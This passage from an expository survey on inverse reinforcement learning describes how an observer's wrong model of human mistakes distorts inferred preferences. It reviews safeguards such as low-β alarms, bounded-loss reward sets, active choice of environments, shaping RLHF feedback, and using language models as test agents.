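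Psychology can shorten the list of possible planners. An observer can then infer the planner and the preferences together, but an incomplete list can mislead it, as in the earlier doughnut example. Shah and colleagues describe a student who underestimates the work on a paper and misses the deadline. An observer whose only explanation for lateness is hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

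Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied joint inference to three language models playing games about shared money and resources. Their preferences cover a player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Five more numbers describe how a player decides:

- how reliably it picks better actions;
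- how much it discounts the future;
- how often it looks only one step ahead;
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action;
- how often it chooses at random.

A low contribution to a common fund might come from selfishness or from short-sightedness, so Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters together and report the uncertainty in each. Their reliability parameter can't be negative, which rules out anti-rational players, and their prior favors near-optimal play. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

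The inferred preferences helped predict play in the other games, but they differed from the preferences the same models showed in standard questionnaires and one-off choices. The models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's payoff in the questionnaires and one-off choices, but almost no weight to their partner's payoff in the games.

Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value, which comes close to a task with a known goal. Models told to care only about the environment had an average inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about using up a common resource. Either the models didn't follow the instruction in the second game or the method inferred their preferences incorrectly, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

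Some researchers use language models with assigned personas to stand in for people, but Abels and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether these simulated populations behave like real ones. Even a perfect stand-in would supply only Christiano's table, without showing which entries were mistakes. A language model might be more useful for judging which choices were mistakes, because the text it learned from is full of such judgements. It would then supply people's normative assumptions, including the ones they disagree about.

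## Checks and safeguards against a wrong decision model

An observer can't confirm a decision model from behaviour alone, but can look for signs that the model is wrong and limit the damage if it is. The usual check is to fit the model to part of an agent's behaviour and see how well it predicts the rest.

### Why good prediction is a weak check

In the earlier example, a person does dull work for 99 days before reaching a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull work can predict more days correctly than one that describes her goal imperfectly.

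A score that takes account of confidence works better here. Suppose the first model gives dull work a probability of 99 per cent every day, while the second gives what she actually does a probability of 97 per cent every day. The total log loss over the 100 days is 5.6 for the first model, mostly because of day 100, and 3.0 for the second. But the first model, which is wrong, scores better again if the second model's probability falls below about 94.5 per cent.

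The available data often make the problem worse. Internet companies more often have short records of many people than long records of one person. If 100 people are each observed once, at a random point in a project that is 99% dull work, about 99 of them will be doing that work, and nothing in the data will connect it to the goal. A longer record may still leave out the important part, as when a browsing history shows a student reading course notes every night but not taking the exam.

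Predicting behaviour in a new situation is a harder test. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, someone who enjoys dull work will ignore it and someone who wants the goal will take it. But some wrong models also predict correctly in new situations. For example, a smoker who wishes to quit may refuse even a treatment that works, because he expects to start again. A model in which he values smoking also predicts the refusal. The impossibility result from the previous section means that no number of such tests can rule out every wrong model.

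### Noticing that no available preference explains the behaviour

Sometimes an agent does something that is impossible under the model. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot treat such a choice as proof that its assumed choice set is wrong and return to a safe default policy. This check is reliable but seldom triggered, because the Boltzmann formula gives some probability to every option in the assumed set.

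A more sensitive check measures how badly the model fits. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have a robot infer β together with the reward function. If none of the robot's candidate reward functions explains what a person does, her behaviour looks random under all of them, and the inferred β is low. The candidates need weights of the same overall size, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

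Suppose a driver takes a scenic road two days in a row because she likes the view. The observer thinks she must care about either speed or cost, and starts with even odds. If she cares about speed, the fast road is worth 1 to her, and the cheap and scenic roads are worth 0. If she cares about cost, the cheap road is worth 1, the scenic road 0.5 and the fast road 0.

| | β fixed at 5 | β either 0 or 5 |
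|---|---|---|
| Probability that she cares about cost, after one trip | 92% | 55% |
| Probability that she cares about cost, after two trips | 99% | 51% |

With β fixed, the observer becomes almost certain that she cares about cost, even though she never takes the cheapest road. An observer who allows for β = 0 gives that value a probability of 97 per cent after two trips. At β = 0 she is equally likely to take any of the three roads regardless of her preferences, so her choices hardly change the observer's opinion about them.

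Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right concern with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, the robot gave similar probabilities to all its candidates and inferred a low β.

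The alarm can fail when a concern missing from the robot's model resembles one the model includes. From a different starting position, some people kept the cup away from both themselves and the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. The alarm can also go off when the model includes the right concern. People who wanted the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked too noisy to interpret, although all 12 together supported the right answer.

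Bobu and colleagues also let people correct the robot by pushing it while it moved. Here the robot estimates β from the effort in the push:

β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²)],

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest push that would change the features the robot knows about by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u\* and β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident. A much smaller push would have lowered it by that amount, so β is low and the robot learns little about the table.

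A study with another 12 people compared this method with a fixed β. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, this method led to behaviour closer to what was intended (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot as better at understanding them or completing the task. We would expect this, since the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing.

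A low β shows only that the behaviour looks random to the observer. Many of the mistakes in earlier sections are regular and look like strong preferences, so checking for a low β misses them when the observer is most confidently wrong. For example, if a driver turns left out of habit ten times in a row, an observer who infers β along with her preferences will conclude that she likes the left-hand road and almost never makes a mistake.

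### Keeping every reward function that could be right

Another safeguard is to draw a weaker conclusion. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe a method that doesn't require a model of anyone's mistakes. For each demonstrator, the observer needs only a limit ε on how much she loses by not acting optimally. The observer keeps every reward function R for which

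best possible value under R − her value under R ≤ ε.

When several demonstrators share the same preferences, the method keeps only the reward functions that satisfy this condition for all of them. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that ε means the same thing for every candidate reward function.

Suppose the left-hand road is worth 0.4 to each of two drivers and the right-hand road 0.6. An observer knows that both drivers have the same values and that these add up to 1, but not what they are. The first driver always turns left out of habit and loses 0.2. If the observer knows that she loses at most 0.2, it can infer that the left-hand road is worth at least 0.4. The second driver always turns right, and the observer knows that she loses at most 0.1, so the left-hand road is worth at most 0.55. The observer still can't tell which road the drivers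 prefer, because the left-hand road could be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.55. But an assistant that turns right can lose at most 0.1, while one that turns left could lose 0.2, so a cautious assistant turns right.

The observer needs a limit that the first driver's loss does not exceed, but it doesn't need to know whether she has a habit, a false belief or a poor view of the road signs. If it assumed that she loses at most 0.1, it would keep only values of 0.45 or more and exclude the true value. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits never exclude a correct reward function. An observer might be able to justify a limit for a trained pilot with a known task, but it is harder to say how much a stranger loses by her own standards before learning what those standards are.

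More demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if a new demonstrator's ε is less than the share of her time spent on new state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. Discounting gives later steps less weight in this share. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and she spends 40 per cent of her time on new ones, an ε below 0.02 guarantees that the set shrinks.

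They also give two conditions under which the set comes close to the set of reward functions that make the truly optimal policy optimal. The simpler is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average ε. The other is that, for every badly wrong reward function, some demonstrator's limit rules it out, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. This second condition requires tight limits, because a limit that allows a large loss rules out very little.

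Methods that seek the single most probable reward function can do worse with the same information. They tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including mistakes. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which their own error bound is arbitrarily small, but the error of a maximum-entropy method stays above a fixed amount. They prove the same for a method based on ranking the demonstrators.

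As with the optimality model, the set always includes a reward function that makes every action equally good. Choosing a single reward function therefore requires an additional rule, which brings back some of the assumptions the method was meant to avoid.

### Choosing environments that separate the candidates

An observer who can choose the conditions under which to watch the agent can reduce the ambiguity. For example, watching the commuter in a wetter month would distinguish her original rewards from their S'-redistributed version, because the two lead to the same choices only at the usual chance of rain.

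*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* automates this choice. The observer has a list of environments with different transition functions and can ask an expert to demonstrate the task in any of them. The method has two phases:

1. The observer goes through the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward function.
2. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would depend most on the aspects of the reward function that are still uncertain, and updates the estimate after each demonstration.

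Once the first phase is long enough, the loss from planning with the inferred rewards falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are on the list. The guarantee also covers new environments, except for loss that depends on aspects of the reward function that no listed environment reveals.

In one test, the observer could choose among 100 mazes with three possible goals. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as an observer that took the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose unsolvable mazes. When every goal was out of reach and the rest of the maze was open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that she had no preference among the other squares.

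Another test used randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations in up to ten environments and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives each method's loss in the worst of these new environments.

| Method | Training environments all differ widely | Training environments differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments actively | 0.029 | 0.126 |
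| IRL, taking environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Variety helped most when all the environments differed widely, and choosing among them helped more when some were nearly redundant. The results for active choice again come from the version without the first phase, which did best although the guarantee doesn't cover it.

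These experts followed the assumed model exactly. For mistaken experts, the guarantee holds only if a single reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour. The loss is then at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is the expert's own loss from acting on slightly wrong rewards, which more data cannot remove. If the only error is in β, the second term grows at most with the square of the relative error, so its upper bound is four times as large for a 20 per cent error as for a 10 per cent error.

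The condition has the same form as Skalse and Abate's description of harmless errors, in which the agent behaves as the model predicts an agent with slightly different preferences would. It can also be very strict. For a ten-step task with β = 1 and features of length at most 1, the weights in the two reward functions can differ by a distance of at most 1/110, counting only the differences that affect behaviour.

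False beliefs can easily violate the condition, as they did for the woman whose prize seemed to change in value when the real odds changed. An observer can therefore check the model by inferring the rewards separately in several different environments and comparing the results. Agreement is weaker evidence for the model than disagreement is against it, because a habit that is equally strong in every environment leads to the same wrong answer each time.

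### Getting people to behave as the model assumes

None of these safeguards changes the agent's behaviour. When people give feedback on purpose, as in RLHF, researchers can also try to make the feedback fit the assumed decision model.

The most common model of how people compare two short stretches of behaviour assumes that, apart from random error, they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Another model assumes they prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one that gives up less of the reward available at the start.

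Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching a goal ten moves away. One three-move path collects a coin but ends 13 moves from the goal, while another collects nothing and ends seven moves away.

| | Path with the coin | Path towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward along the path | −2 | −3 |
| Best possible reward afterwards | 37 | 43 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

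A person who judges by total reward picks the path with the coin 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, whereas one who judges by regret picks the other path more than 99 per cent of the time. The rewards along the two paths differ only by the coin, so an observer who wrongly assumes that the second person judges by total reward concludes that a coin is worth −5 to her.

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that regret predicted people's comparisons better than total reward did and led to better inferred rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried instead to make people follow whichever model the program assumes. They taught participants the scoring rules of a driving game like the one above, so they knew which rewards the program should recover. They then tried four interventions:

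| Intervention | Closer to the total-reward model? | Better inferred rewards? | Closer to the regret model? | Better inferred rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's total reward or regret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in the same game | Yes | No, worse | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in a different game | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Slightly | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |

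The first intervention requires knowing the true rewards, so it isn't practical when the aim is to discover them. The last takes almost no extra effort. The researchers asked people which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making", instead of which path they preferred. In a version of the game with random events, changing the question had no significant effect in the intended direction.

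The first intervention had about 40 people in each group, and the others had only nine or ten. The researchers judged improvements in the inferred rewards by looking at graphs. People who learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to learn another also reported more trouble concentrating. Without any training, people's answers fitted the regret model better than the trained group's answers fitted the total-reward model. When a more accurate model is available, using it may therefore be easier than training people to follow a less accurate one.

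A program can also tell people what to pay attention to. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that works out which features a person neglected in her demonstrations. It discards what it seemed to learn about those features, then asks her to compare pairs of movements that differ in them, explaining with each question which features to focus on. In simulations with few questions, starting from the corrected beliefs improved results by up to 30.8 per cent over a standard method. In a user study, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations helped.

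The explanation introduces a new assumption, which is that she ignores every other feature when she answers. If the robot asks about the distance to a person and she chooses a movement because it stays further from a laptop, the robot will misread her answer.

### Testing on agents whose rewards are known

Researchers can check an inference method directly if they already know what the agent wants. Simulated agents make this easy, but they usually make only the mistakes that the researchers thought of in advance. The driving game is a more realistic test because real people made the comparisons, and the researchers still knew the rewards because they had taught them to the participants. However, people may not judge a game score the same way they judge things they care about in their own lives.

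Language models are another possible test case, because researchers can tell them what to aim for and collect thousands of their choices. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and the language model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The probability of reply u is proportional to

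exp(α[w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression]).

The first term measures how well the listener could work out the true rating from the reply, and the second measures how good a rating the listener would infer. The third measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The constant α plays the role of β, and the researchers infer it together with the weights.

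Murthy and colleagues instructed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, be kind or balance the two. The inferred weights moved in the expected directions for all three companies' models, and moved further than people's weights under similar instructions. This is good evidence that the method detects a change in goals. It doesn't show that the sizes of the weights are right, because an instruction to be kind doesn't specify how much kindness should count.

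The fitted model had a mean squared error of 0.03 on held-back replies, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. Doing better than random parameters is a weak test, and it measures prediction, which can be accurate even when the inferred preferences are wrong.

Murthy and colleagues build on a view of RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning, for which they cite Joselowitz and colleagues (2025). On this view, a language model trained by RLHF can serve as a test case, since its developers can compare the inferred reward function with the one they used. This test is limited because the model may not have adopted the training reward function as its goal. When Murthy and colleagues followed smaller models through such training, the choice of starting model had a more lasting effect on the inferred weights than the choice of feedback data. If an inferred reward function differs from the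 one used in training, either the inference or the training may have failed.

### When copying is enough

Someone who only wants a program to do what an expert does may not need to infer the expert's preferences. In the test with random environments, copying the expert worked about as well as IRL when all the environments revealed the same information about her rewards. Even in new environments, copying her behavior from one environment worked better than IRL from one environment (see the earlier table). Inferring a reward function for use elsewhere is worthwhile only if the evidence distinguishes it from other reward functions.

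Copying becomes harder when the program can't do everything the expert can. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, where "misspecification" means a limit on what the program can do, not an error about how the expert decides. A self-driving car may not recognise a traffic officer's hand signals, and a humanoid robot has different joints from a person. Such a program will inevitably make some mistakes, and it needs to practise in the environment to find out which ones are serious.

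Imitating each step as closely as possible can be the wrong approach. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend that the learner also practise from situations it can reach by itself, such as those recorded during less skilful attempts.

Their program looks for the policy π that minimises

the largest value, over all R in a chosen class, of [expert's value under R − π's value under R].

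If the expert's true reward function is in the class, the program falls short of her by no more than this amount. This bound doesn't require identifying that function or assuming anything about how she decides.

They also prove a limit on the loss for a method that knows the transition function and chooses from a finite list of policies. With unlimited demonstrations, the program's value falls short of the expert's by at most

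3d / (1 − γ),

where d, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how far the closest policy on the list is from matching how often she takes each action in each state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 30d. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the limit is informative only when d is below a third.

If the program will act in a different environment from the expert, it needs further protection, such as the imaginary opponent that Viano and colleagues used. Even a program that copies an expert perfectly will repeat her mistakes.
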